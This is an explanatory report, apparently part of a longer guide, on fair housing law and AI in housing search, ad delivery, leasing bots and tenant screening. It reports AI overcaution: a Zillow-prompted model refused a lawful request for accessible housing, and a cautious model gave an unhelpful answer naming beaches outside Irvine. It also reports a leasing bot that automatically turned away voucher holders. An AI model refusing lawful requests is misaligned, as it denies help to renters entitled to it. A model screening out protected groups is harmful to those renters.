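In most of the pairs, the compliant text is about a building, an amenity or the user's needs, while the noncompliant text is about what sort of people live there or who should stay away. The rules on religion generally allow a search for homes near a place of worship but not a preference for a particular religious community. The rules on race are stricter and prohibit any stated or implied preference.

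A user doesn't break the law by typing one of the phrases on the right. *A Recipe For Building a Compliant Real Estate Chatbot* (Madani, Bagalkotkar and colleagues, 2024) calls a query non-compliant when it could lead the model to give a non-compliant answer.

Some labels are debatable. FairHome accepts "great for families", but Frank objected to ChatGPT's "family-friendly" listings, and a reader without children might reasonably take the phrase as a hint that the homes aren't meant for them. In another example, a reply that lists "rental options for single mom under 1000$" fails. The problem is the label, so the assistant could delete "for single mom" and keep the list.

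The voucher rule applies in states and cities that bar landlords from discriminating by source of income. Where landlords can legally refuse vouchers, an assistant that hides a "no vouchers" policy may cause the mother with a voucher to pay an application fee before she finds out.

### How schools and crime can stand in for race

Most parents who ask for good schools mean just that. But common school ratings depend heavily on test scores, which tend to rise with family income, and income differs by race in most American cities. An assistant that names only the areas with the highest ratings can therefore end up listing much the same places as a list of the whitest areas. Figures on how much pupils improve each year come closer to measuring what the school itself contributes than average scores do.

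Crime figures are also incomplete, because they include only the crimes that residents report or police find. If two areas each have 100 thefts a year, but police record 70 in one and 50 in the other, the first appears to have 40 percent more theft. Bridget Frey, then Redfin's chief technology officer, told a conference in 2023 that some crime data reflects differences in policing.

People also use both subjects as "code words" for race or national origin, as New Jersey Realtors' *NJ Licensees Should Continue Exercising Caution Despite New HUD Guidance* (2026) reminds agents.

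Trainor thinks the worry about proxies itself depends on racial stereotypes, because families of every race care about crime and schools. His view that equal advice isn't steering is persuasive as an account of different treatment under federal law. But it depends on every client getting the same advice, and the Chicago results suggest that some models don't give it. Michael Akinwumi, one of the researchers behind those results, told agents in a webinar that steering gets worse the more a user tells the system (Larsen 2026, *The Fair Housing Question*), though his team's figures support that only weakly.

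Some listing sites have removed crime data. Trainor recounts that in late 2021 Realtor.com took down all of its crime data, Redfin argued that no real estate site should show any, and Trulia removed its own a week after Redfin. He blames a memorandum President Biden signed in January 2021. Atlanta Agent Magazine's *HUD gives green light to agents sharing crime, school-quality data to clients* (2026) notes that the memorandum mentions neither crime nor schools, and attributes the removals to fear of steering accusations. Redfin's stated reason was poor data. School ratings have largely stayed on the sites, although they raise much the same concern about steering.

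Realtor.com also told buyers that agents "legally can't answer" questions about neighborhood safety. That was wrong. HUD has said that factual conversations about crime and schools do not in themselves violate federal law, and even the cautious New Jersey Realtors accepts this.

State law may be stricter. New York wrote disparate impact into its Human Rights Law in December 2025. *New York Codifies Disparate Impact* (Dolgetta, 2026) warns New York agents that discussing crime or schools could lead to a claim, even if they do it consistently and in good faith. Dolgetta advises them to leave their scripts unchanged and direct clients to objective outside sources. He cites no case in which an agent lost after giving every client the same figures, so the danger may be smaller than he suggests.

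An assistant that serves the whole country is safest giving everyone the same figures from a named source and leaving out adjectives such as "rough" or "desirable". The National Association of Realtors gives human agents similar advice. The assistant should also treat neighborhoods alike. If it brings up crime unprompted for a mostly Black area but only when asked for a mostly white one, it exaggerates the Black area's drawbacks even if every figure is correct.

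### Descriptions that the model writes

Agents and landlords also use models to write listings. In *Assessing Sources of Bias*, Samad, Lam and colleagues tested seven models on 800 properties in the same four cities as their ZIP code audit. They picked properties at random from areas with a Black, Hispanic or White majority and from integrated areas. Only some prompts included the ZIP code, the surroundings or a buyer's race.

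The researchers scored each description for sentiment, or how positive its language was. The scores were high throughout and barely changed with the prompt. This is only mildly reassuring, because nearly all property advertising is positive. "Culturally rich" and "prestigious" would both score well, yet they suggest different neighbors. It would be more useful to compare which features appear in the descriptions for each group, and the researchers planned further work on meaning.

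A more worrying early result is that the models produced more "language related hallucinations" when the prompt named a race, even with the ZIP code hidden. The term presumably means invented details about language. If a model made up a line about Spanish-speaking neighbors, for example, the listing would describe the neighborhood in ethnic terms, which HUD's 1995 memo warns against.

Search assistants also write neighborhood descriptions. In the Zillow app, ChatGPT drafts them, and Zillow removes any that its classifier flags. The classifier should catch descriptions that call an area "perfect for" a protected group. But descriptions of Black, Jewish or Latino neighborhoods are more likely to mention heritage or places of worship, so it might flag them more often. Those neighborhoods would then appear without descriptions beside white areas that still had them, and users wouldn't learn what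 those neighborhoods offer. Zillow could check for this by comparing removal rates across neighborhoods.

### Five borderline requests

Madani and colleagues trained their chatbot to refuse outright only when a query contained toxic or hateful language. In other cases, they trained it to explain the legal problem, answer the lawful part of the request and refer the user elsewhere if necessary. The replies below follow that pattern.

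1. "We're Jewish. Which neighborhoods would suit us?" The assistant explains that it doesn't choose areas by religion. It offers to find homes within walking distance of a synagogue, a kosher grocery or a Jewish day school, and asks which of these the family needs. It doesn't recommend an area for its "Jewish community".
2. "How much of Kingsessing is Black?" The assistant replies that it doesn't use race to suggest homes and links to the Census Bureau's figures. A company that takes the more open view could quote the figure and its year. Either way, the listings stay the same.
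3. "I need a safe area with good schools for my two kids." The assistant asks what worries her most, such as burglary or traffic. For every area within her budget, it gives reported crime, test scores and pupils' yearly progress, with sources and the city average. She decides which areas to rule out.
4. "Find me a quiet building with no young children." The assistant says that it can't select buildings by whether families live there. It offers top-floor apartments, solid construction and streets away from bars and traffic. If the user is old enough, it can also mention communities for people over 55.
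5. "Will my voucher cover this apartment?" The assistant compares the rent and utilities with the local payment standard, the amount on which the housing authority bases its subsidy for that household. It suggests confirming the result with the authority. If the listing refuses vouchers in a place that protects source of income, it tells her that the refusal may be illegal and where she can complain.

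### What refusals cost

Refusing all five would be simpler, but it would deny most of these users help that the law allows. In its 2024 article, Zillow described a prompt that told a model to politely decline any query that referred to a protected class. The model then turned down three sample requests. It correctly refused requests for a neighborhood with a particular racial makeup and for apartments that don't take housing assistance, but it also refused someone looking for a home with accessible features. Zillow acknowledged that such refusals could alienate users "who already face barriers".

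Cautious answers can also be wrong or unhelpful. In an example from Madani and colleagues, a Christian user wanted neighborhoods in Irvine, California, that had access to beaches and matched their beliefs. GPT-4o suggested areas such as Turtle Rock, with driving times to the coast and the names of churches. The researchers' own model explained the law, praised Irvine's "beautiful beaches" and proposed Crystal Cove, Laguna Niguel and Newport Beach. None of these places is in Irvine, which has no ocean beaches. The model also left out churches, although FairHome's rules would have allowed it to include them. GPT-4o went too far when it matched "Christian communities" to the user's faith, but much of its answer was lawful and more useful.

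People new to a city lose the most when an assistant declines to answer a question, because they have no neighbors or colleagues to ask. They may also take the same question to a general chatbot with fewer restrictions and get a stereotype in reply.

Refusals themselves become a fair housing problem when they fall mainly on certain groups. To find a suitable home, a wheelchair user has to mention accessibility and a parent has to mention children. Suppose an assistant declines 1 percent of lawful requests from users without children but 8 percent of those from parents, because the word "children" triggers refusals. Parents would then get worse service because of their familial status, even if every refusal cited the Fair Housing Act.

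## How advertising systems choose who sees a home

A housing assistant can answer only the people who come to it, but advertisements reach people earlier. An online ad can miss a renter at either of two stages. The first is targeting, when the advertiser chooses who is eligible to see the ad, such as adults within 20 miles of Charlotte. The second is delivery, when the platform chooses which eligible people see it, favoring those it expects to respond.

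Discriminatory targeting leaves a record of the advertiser's choice. In 2016, ProPublica reporters bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". The platform's delivery of an ad can have a similar result even when the advertiser targets everyone.

### How a neutral audience becomes a skewed one

Facebook holds an auction each time it has room for an ad in someone's feed. All the ads whose audience includes that person compete, and the one with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

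Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers generally set a budget, and Meta, which owns Facebook, bids on their behalf.

Suppose a landlord advertises apartments to 1,000 people, half of them Black and half white, with a bid of $2 per click. The quality score is 1 cent for everyone, but past clicks lead the software to predict a slightly higher response from the white users. The best rival ad in each auction is worth anywhere from 3 to 8 cents, with every value equally likely. (All these numbers are invented.)

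| | White users | Black users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible to see the ad | 500 | 500 |
| Predicted chance of a click | 3% | 2% |
| Total value of the landlord's ad | 7 cents | 5 cents |
| Share of auctions the ad wins | 80% | 40% |
| Users who see the ad | 400 | 200 |

An ad can reach twice as many white users as Black users even when the landlord chose a balanced audience. The software can cause this without knowing anyone's race if it uses information that correlates with both race and clicks, such as where people live or which pages they follow.

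Competition between advertisers can also skew an audience. If other companies pay more to reach women, a landlord with a small budget will lose more of the auctions to show ads to women and end up with a mostly male audience.

### The 2019 experiments on Facebook

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed in *Discrimination through optimization* that both effects were real. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads and kept the targeting the same within each experiment, so any difference in the audience had to come from delivery.

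In one experiment, researchers varied only the daily ad budget, between $1 and $50. Audiences were over 55 percent men for the cheapest campaigns and under 45 percent men for the most expensive ones.

Pictures had a larger effect. An ad about bodybuilding went mostly to men and one about cosmetics almost entirely to women. To find out whether users' reactions caused this, the researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. The audience for the "male" squares was still about 60 percent men, compared with about 45 percent for the "female" ones. Since users couldn't see the pictures, Facebook's software was probably classifying the images itself and predicting who would like them.

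Race was harder to measure because Facebook told advertisers their viewers' region but not their race. The researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to compile and upload a list of 400,000 white voters from the Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington areas and 400,000 Black voters from other areas, including Charlotte. A viewer in Charlotte was therefore almost certainly Black. The researchers ran each housing ad again with the regions reversed, in case people in Charlotte liked different homes.

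The housing ads offered rentals or homes for sale, some cheap and some luxurious. Some ads reached an audience that was over 72 percent Black, while others, with the same targeting and bidding strategy, reached one that was only 51 percent Black. A non-housing control ad reached an audience with a Black share close to the highest among the housing ads. The skew therefore came from ads for certain homes reaching audiences with a smaller Black share than an ordinary ad would. Ali and colleagues found little difference by sex, and they tested too few ads to estimate how common the racial skew was.

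Other researchers have since found skewed delivery in ads for jobs, credit and education. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) describes a study in which the same job ads ran on Facebook and LinkedIn. Facebook's delivery had a significant gender bias and LinkedIn's did not, which suggests that a platform can avoid at least some of the skew.

### From private lawsuits to a federal settlement

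The National Fair Housing Alliance sued Facebook over its ad targeting tools in 2018. HUD filed an administrative complaint on August 13 of that year. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, HUD's complaint covered ad delivery as well as targeting.

Facebook settled the private litigation in March 2019. According to Housing Online, the other parties were the National Fair Housing Alliance, the ACLU and the Communications Workers of America, a union. Fortune (2019) and Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Facebook agreed to put ads for housing, jobs and credit in a separate portal, where advertisers could no longer target people by age, gender or ZIP code. Advertisers also had to target an area of a minimum size, so that they couldn't single out one neighborhood.

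These terms dealt mainly with targeting. Later that month, HUD charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act, and Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. Ali and colleagues published their evidence on that question in April.

Facebook chose to fight the charge in federal court, so HUD referred the case to the Justice Department. The department sued in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. It was the department's first case about algorithmic bias under the Act. The Justice Department made three allegations:

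- Meta let and encouraged advertisers to use protected characteristics to decide who was eligible to see a housing ad.
- A tool called Lookalike Audience, later Special Ad Audience, considered those characteristics when it searched for people similar to an advertiser's existing customers.
- The delivery system relied partly on race, sex and national origin to decide who received the ad.

The 2019 settlement did not fix the problem with the audience tool. Imana and colleagues cite an outside audit that found demographic bias in the Special Ad Audience version too.

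The department argued both disparate treatment and disparate impact. For disparate treatment, it claimed that Meta intentionally classified users by protected characteristics and designed algorithms that relied on those characteristics. Because the case settled, no court decided whether this argument was right. A home-seeker could also make it against an AI housing assistant.

Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act but trivial for a company of its size. The more important terms required Meta to drop Special Ad Audience for housing ads, offer no targeting options related to protected characteristics, and build a system to correct the disparities in delivery. If the department had found that system inadequate, the settlement would have ended and the lawsuit would have continued.

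### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It is meant to make the people who see a housing ad resemble the people who could have seen it. It handles sex and race separately and starts working once an ad is running.

1. The system identifies the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. In practice it uses a sample, normally of 6,000 users.
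2. It determines each group's share of that audience. Users report their own sex, but Meta has to estimate race.
3. It calculates each group's eligible ratio. This is the group's share of all the ad impressions the eligible audience received in those 30 days. An impression is one appearance of an ad on someone's screen.
4. It calculates each group's delivery ratio, which is the group's share of this particular ad's impressions.
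5. If the two ratios differ, it changes the advertiser's bids to bring them closer together.

Meta estimates race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with the racial makeup of their ZIP code. Suppose 50 percent of people with a certain surname are white, 40 percent are Black and 10 percent belong to other groups. A user with that surname lives in a ZIP code with 3 of every 100,000 white Americans, 12 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 3 of every 100,000 others. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 150, 480 and 30, so the estimated chance that the user is Black is 480 out of 660, or 73 percent, which is above Meta's 50 percent threshold.

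If the user moves to a ZIP code where the first two figures are reversed, the same calculation gives an 80 percent chance that the user is white. The method is therefore weakest for people who live where few others of their race do. It may count a Black family in a mostly white suburb as white, and the system could then miss a disparity that affects such families.

The size of the disparity is called the variance:

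Variance = ½ × the sum of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio| over all groups

Here is an invented apartment ad:

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 27% | 15% | 12 points |
| Hispanic | 18% | 20% | 2 points |
| White | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The differences add up to 24 points. The formula halves that total, giving a variance of 12 percent, because every misplaced impression counts twice, once for the group that gained it and once for the group that lost it.

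A machine-learning module then raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer. It uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance to predict which change will narrow the gaps, but does not receive the viewer's race or sex. In the earlier auction, raising the landlord's bid for Black users from $2 to $3 would lift the ad's total value from 5 cents to 7 cents, and the ad would win as many auctions for them as it does for white users.

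### Meta's targets and what the reviewer found

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. Meta proposed and pays the independent reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse published its first report in June 2023, when the targets were lower. The later results come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) and cover May to August of that year. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

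| Variance limit | First target | First result | Final target | 2024 result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's exactly, but this is a limited check because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. Guidehouse also tested the method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the 50 percent threshold for estimating race, but it considered that threshold reasonable and in line with common practice.

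The limits are also looser than they seem. If Black users account for 10 percent of an ad's eligible impressions and all of those impressions go to white users instead, the variance is exactly 10 percent, so the ad would pass even though it reached no Black users.

### An outside test of the new system

Imana and colleagues ran the first fully independent test of VRS. They bought 36 pairs of ads, at $20 per ad, and labeled one ad in each pair as housing to turn the system on. The ads were for things likely to produce a skew, such as golf and a hair product associated with Black women. The researchers did not use real housing ads because Meta requires advertisers to label them.

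VRS clearly reduced the variance by race. In all 18 tests that measured race, the variance was above 10 percent without VRS and below 10 percent with it, and in 15 of them VRS brought it below 5 percent. The researchers had no access to Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the VRS ads, which probably makes the system look slightly better than it is. But the audience for the hair product was 60 to 65 percent Black without VRS and 43 to 44 percent with it, and that change does not depend on the estimate.

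Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced plans to extend the system beyond housing, and Meta later applied it to job and credit ads. When the researchers labeled the hair ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55 to 60 percent Black. The system worked well only where Meta had legally binding targets.

On average, an ad reached 9.8 percent fewer people with VRS on, and reaching each person cost the advertiser 12 percent more. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups the researchers compared saw less of the ad. VRS can meet the targets by showing an ad less to everyone, because the settlement doesn't require total impressions to stay the same.

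Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, and Imana and colleagues identify several other gaps:

- The targets count impressions, not people. An ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times is perfectly balanced.
- A small ad counts as much as a large one. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of impressions, so Meta could in theory leave most impressions uncorrected and still meet the 81 percent target for race. There is no evidence that it did.
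- The system covers only race and sex. It would not register a housing ad that reached no parents or no disabled people.
- It doesn't check combinations. If an ad reached only Black men and white women, in equal numbers, both race and sex could look balanced.

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler approach. They split the $20 equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women and ran a separate campaign for each group. In nearly all their tests, each group saw more of the ad than it did under VRS. Landlords couldn't do this themselves because Meta doesn't let housing advertisers target by race or sex. Meta could do it for them, but it would then be using people's estimated race to decide who sees a home, which might expose it to a disparate treatment claim.

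### After June 2026

The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would last through June 27, 2026. Neither the department nor Meta appears to have announced an extension, so the oversight has probably ended. It is unclear whether Meta still uses VRS or aims for the same targets. The latest review listed on the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, covers the period to August 2024.

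The targeting limits were still in place shortly before the oversight was due to end. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated on May 21, 2026, bars housing advertisers from choosing an age range, a gender or a ZIP code, and from using lookalike audiences. In the United States, advertisers must include everyone within at least 15 miles of any place they select. But these rules don't show whether Meta still corrects ad delivery. Anyone could check by repeating the outside test with less than $1,500 worth of ads.

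### The Equal Rights Center's case in Washington

Private groups can still sue over ad delivery. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organization, sued Meta in a local court in Washington, D.C. The group alleges that Meta shows ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users and ads for public colleges disproportionately to white users, even when the colleges haven't asked it to. The case concerns education, but its reasoning could apply to housing ads.

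In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court refused to dismiss the Equal Rights Center's case against Meta. A court assumes at that stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so her ruling does not mean they have been proved. In her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, she held that the Center had identified a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, and had adequately linked it to a racial disparity. Many disparate impact claims fail at that step. She also rejected Meta's Section 230 defense, because the alleged harm came from how Meta steered the ads, not from what the colleges had written in them.

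The Equal Rights Center also made a consumer protection claim. Meta tells users that it shows them the ads most relevant to them, and the Center argues that this is misleading if race partly determines the selection. Under the D.C. law, the Center doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. A company that promises "homes chosen for you" might face a similar claim if its assistant chose them partly by race.

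Brody, who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, wrote that it was still pending in November 2025. He answers Meta's relevance argument with *Henderson v. United States* (1950), in which a railroad defended its segregated dining cars by pointing to low demand from Black passengers. The Supreme Court ruled that the railroad could not justify refusing a passenger by showing that it served "persons like him" on average. Predicted clicks are also averages, so a Black renter who wants an apartment does not benefit from an accurate prediction that people like her seldom click on its ad.

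### What carries over to housing assistants

An assistant that learns from engagement could develop the same skew as an ad auction. Listing sites have good commercial reasons to rank homes by how likely a user is to click or enquire. Suppose renters with vouchers have rarely clicked on apartments in a wealthy suburb because landlords there used to turn them away. A ranking model trained on those clicks would rank the suburb's apartments lower for the mother with a voucher, even if the law now requires the landlords to accept it. Lo's test of ranking could not have detected this, because the models had no click history.

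Meta's settlement with the Justice Department also offers a useful precedent for regulators. The two sides agreed on how to measure the outcome and how large a disparity to allow, even though they never agreed on whether anyone had intended to discriminate. This did not require Meta to keep a record of any user's race.

The measurement is harder to transfer to housing assistants because VRS depends on a fixed audience. Each ad has a list of people who could have seen it, and VRS compares their makeup with that of the people who did. A conversation has no such list, so when a user asks where to live without naming a town, nobody can say which users should have heard about Ardmore.

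A listing site could still build something close to an eligible audience for each home. Suppose an apartment fits the budget, location and number of bedrooms that 1,000 renters have stated. Those renters are the audience, because the assistant could reasonably have recommended the apartment to any of them. If 30 percent of them are Black, but only 18 percent of those who received the recommendation are, the variance is 12 percent, as in the apartment ad above. This method works only if the assistant draws on a fixed set of listings and records what each renter asked for. It also misses anything the assistant said about the apartment, which could vary by renter, whereas an ad usually has the same words for everyone.

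It would be a mistake for housing assistants to copy Meta's remedy, the Variance Reduction System (VRS). VRS adjusts bids to bring the group totals closer to balance, and a person who sees one more apartment ad loses very little. But an assistant that recommended a suburb to a Black renter to improve its totals would be choosing her neighborhood because of her race.

### Ads inside chat assistants

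Companies have started to put ads in chatbots as well. ChatGPT has shown ads to some users in the United States since early 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI, or any other company that sells chatbot ads, restricts housing ads the way Meta does.

Meta's targeting rules would not be enough in a chatbot. They remove options from a menu advertisers use, but a chatbot can match an ad to what the user has just written. If a renter mentions her two children and her voucher, the system could use either to predict which buildings' ads she is unlikely to click. To prevent this, the company could let the ad system use only the location, price and number of bedrooms she asked for. It would also need to record which housing ads were eligible for each conversation and which one appeared, because otherwise nobody outside the company could repeat the kind of test that exposed the skew on Facebook.

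## How leasing assistants and screening tools turn renters away

At many large buildings, an automated leasing assistant now answers a renter's first message, and screening software evaluates her application. She can lose the apartment before any employee reads what she wrote.

### From first message to decision

Suppose the mother with a voucher finds a two-bedroom for $2,000 and writes to the building. She could lose it at any of these stages:

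| Stage | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| First reply | The assistant says the building takes no vouchers, or never answers her question. |
| Questions | It asks about her income and children, then stops offering apartments. |
| Tour | It gives her a number to call, while other renters book online for the same day. |
| Application | It says she is unlikely to qualify, so she doesn't risk the fee. |
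| Screening | Software gives her a low score or finds an old criminal record. |
| Decision | Staff reject her without checking the result and allow no appeal. |

Turning a renter away requires a formal rejection only at the last stage. At earlier stages, the renter may give up and leave no application on file. A company that audits only its applications will miss everyone its assistant discouraged from applying.

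Small gaps also add up. If Black renters get past each of five stages 95 percent as often as white renters, they reach a lease only 77 percent as often.

Income rules can exclude voucher holders without mentioning vouchers. Many landlords require a monthly income of three times the rent. If a renter's voucher covers $1,500 of a $2,000 rent, she needs an income of $6,000 when the rule is applied to the full rent, but only $1,500 when it is applied to the $500 she pays herself. An assistant that uses the full rent will turn away nearly everyone with a voucher, because only low-income households qualify for one. Washington State makes landlords subtract the voucher first, so an assistant that works in several states has to know which calculation applies.

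Asking how a renter will pay lets a landlord filter people by the answer. Entrata, a property software company, ran a leasing call center for an apartment building in Washington, D.C. In a settlement over voucher discrimination, the D.C. Attorney General's office required Entrata to review its work for every client in places that protect source of income. Its evaluations may no longer include source-of-income questions that could lead to discrimination. An assistant needs to know about a voucher to apply an income rule correctly, but it can ask after offering a tour.

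In a May 2024 federal complaint, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) and two other groups alleged that Tenant Turner, a rental software platform, let landlords limit online tour booking for people with vouchers. Tenant Turner replied that these renters could still contact the landlord directly. They can, but a renter who has to wait for a call back can easily lose an apartment to someone who booked a tour online in two minutes.

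### The automated refusals at Harbor Group's buildings

In the best-known case about a leasing assistant, Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a housing voucher, wanted to rent at Northgate Crossing Apartments in Wheeling, a Chicago suburb. Harbor Group Management ran the complex, and PERQ, a software company, supplied its leasing assistant. According to Open Communities (2024), a fair housing nonprofit, the assistant told her that the building would not accept her voucher.

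Open Communities started investigating in February 2023. It examined 99 properties according to the Daily Northwestern's *Illinois housing management companies to settle with Open Communities* (2024), or more than 100 according to the nonprofit itself. WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* reports over 100 automated replies that turned away people who asked about vouchers. The complaint, quoted in Carey's *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination* (2023), describes a blanket "no Section 8" policy (Section 8 is the common name for the federal voucher program).

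The nonprofit and Richardson sued Harbor, PERQ and others in federal court in September 2023. Illinois had banned discrimination by source of income that year, but the federal Act does not ban it, so the plaintiffs argued that the policy discriminated by race. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) states that Black people make up 78 percent of voucher holders in Illinois and 85 percent in the Chicago area.

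The parties settled within four months. The judge signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, on January 23, 2024, according to Law360. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* describes its main terms:

- Harbor will not deny housing to voucher holders solely because of their source of income.
- For two years, Harbor will report voucher applications and denials in eight states to Open Communities.
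- PERQ will not supply any client with a bot that violates the Fair Housing Act by automatically denying voucher holders.
- Open Communities will help both companies write the assistant's replies about vouchers and will provide fair housing training.

The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and the financial terms are confidential.

Open Communities called PERQ's assistant "preprogrammed", so, unlike the models in the audits, it was probably repeating a set answer about vouchers rather than drawing on associations from its training data. If the allegations are right, the assistant worked as intended and the policy was the problem. A paired test by race would have missed this, as it would have missed the problem with Redfin's minimum prices.

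### When refusing vouchers is race discrimination

Suppose 1,000 Black renters and 1,000 white renters write to a landlord whose AI assistant turns away everyone with a housing voucher. If 20 percent of the Black renters and 5 percent of the white renters have vouchers, the assistant turns away 200 Black renters and 50 white renters. The remaining 80 percent of Black renters and 95 percent of white renters can go on to the next stage.

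From these numbers, the plaintiff would say that the policy excludes Black renters four times as often as white renters, while the landlord would say that Black renters pass 84 percent as often (80 divided by 95). The landlord's ratio would meet a rule of thumb from employment law, which treats a pass rate below 80 percent of the most successful group's as evidence of discrimination. That rule doesn't bind courts in housing cases, and it suits this situation badly because it makes a total ban on a mostly Black group look mild.

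The number of renters matters too. If only 20 people of each race had written to the building, the assistant would have turned away four Black renters and one white renter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Plaintiffs therefore benefit when a landlord uses one assistant at many buildings, because the same rule is applied to a much larger sample of renters.

A racial gap satisfies only the first part of the disparate impact test. The landlord can then argue that vouchers bring inspections, paperwork and delays, and the plaintiff can reply that the landlord could accept vouchers and still check each renter's history. Whether the plaintiff's argument succeeds depends heavily on the court. In *Knapp v. Eagle Property Management* (1995), the federal appeals court that covers Illinois reasoned that landlords join the voucher program voluntarily, so declining to take part can't support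 a disparate impact claim. Harbor could have relied on that ruling had it not settled. In *Graoch Associates* (2007), the appeals court that covers Kentucky refused to rule out all such claims but decided for the landlord. The Texas landlords in the Lincoln Property case also won.

Refusing housing vouchers can be illegal race discrimination under federal law, but a plaintiff with only that argument will probably struggle. Where state or local law bans discrimination based on source of income, the refusal itself is usually the violation, and the plaintiff doesn't need statistics about race. If a landlord has buildings in places with and without these laws, its assistant can't safely give the same answer about vouchers everywhere.

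Han (2026), in *Greystar faces 114 housing voucher discrimination complaints*, reports that a group filed complaints against Greystar, a very large apartment manager, over voucher refusals in six states and Washington, D.C. The group had been testing the company since October 2025. It is unclear whether any of these refusals came from software.

### A score that ignored the voucher

Mary Louis, a 54-year-old Black woman, had a voucher that paid about 69 percent of her rent. When she applied for an apartment in Massachusetts, Metropolitan Management Group rejected her because of her SafeRent Score, which the screening company SafeRent sells to landlords. She offered references from landlords and an employer, but Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She ended up in an apartment that cost $200 more a month, in an area with more crime.

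She and another renter, Monica Douglas, sued SafeRent in 2022. Judge Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, describes the score as the plaintiffs alleged it to work:

1. SafeRent collects information on the applicant's credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions.
2. A secret formula turns it into a score between 200 and 800, which is supposed to predict how good a tenant she will be.
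3. The landlord chooses a minimum score without knowing how SafeRent calculates it.
4. SafeRent compares the two and reports "accept", "decline" or "accept with conditions".

The formula gave no credit for a voucher, although a housing authority pays its share of the rent directly to the landlord. Louis's voucher would have covered $1,380 of a $2,000 rent, leaving only $620 for her to pay. The score also counted debts unrelated to rent.

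In October 2021, the median credit score was 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers. A landlord who sets one minimum score for everyone will therefore tend to reject Black and Hispanic applicants at higher rates than white applicants.

SafeRent asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that landlords, not SafeRent, make housing decisions. Judge Kelley refused in July 2023. The Fair Housing Act prohibits making a home unavailable, she reasoned, and does not limit liability to whoever makes the final decision. On the facts alleged, SafeRent effectively controlled the outcome, because only SafeRent could change the formula and landlords relied on its result. She also didn't fault the plaintiffs for not knowing how much each factor counted, since SafeRent kept that secret. She did dismiss their claim under the state's consumer protection law.

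The court was generous to the plaintiffs in accepting credit statistics for the whole population, without figures on who had applied for these apartments. At trial, they would have needed to show that the score caused more rejections. Douglas's experience might have helped SafeRent, because her landlord accepted her on appeal despite her score, which suggests that some landlords made their own decisions.

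The parties settled before trial. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent paid up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.1 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers and up to $10,000 each for Louis and Douglas. After administrative costs, the rest went to Massachusetts voucher holders whom landlords had rejected because of their scores.

The conditions matter more for other vendors. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score or an accept/decline recommendation for an applicant who uses a voucher, unless the National Fair Housing Alliance or another agreed organization has found the score valid for voucher holders. Landlords who use its standard models must certify that an applicant has no voucher before getting a score. These conditions also apply outside Massachusetts.

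SafeRent can still send landlords the underlying records and an ordinary credit score from another company. A landlord can therefore still reject a voucher holder for poor credit, but now has to make that judgment itself.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) keeps the court in charge of disputes for five years after SafeRent makes the changes. It also states that the settlement is not an admission of liability. Settlements also create no precedent, so Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, overstates the result when it tells landlords that the settlement "established" that both vendors and operators face liability.

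### A criminal-record filter that the landlord controlled

Carmen Arroyo wanted to bring her son Mikhail home after an accident in 2015 left him with a severe brain injury. In April 2016 she asked to move to a two-bedroom apartment in her Connecticut building. WinnResidential, which managed the building, checked Mikhail with CrimSAFE, a tool that searches criminal records for landlords. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential rejected him.

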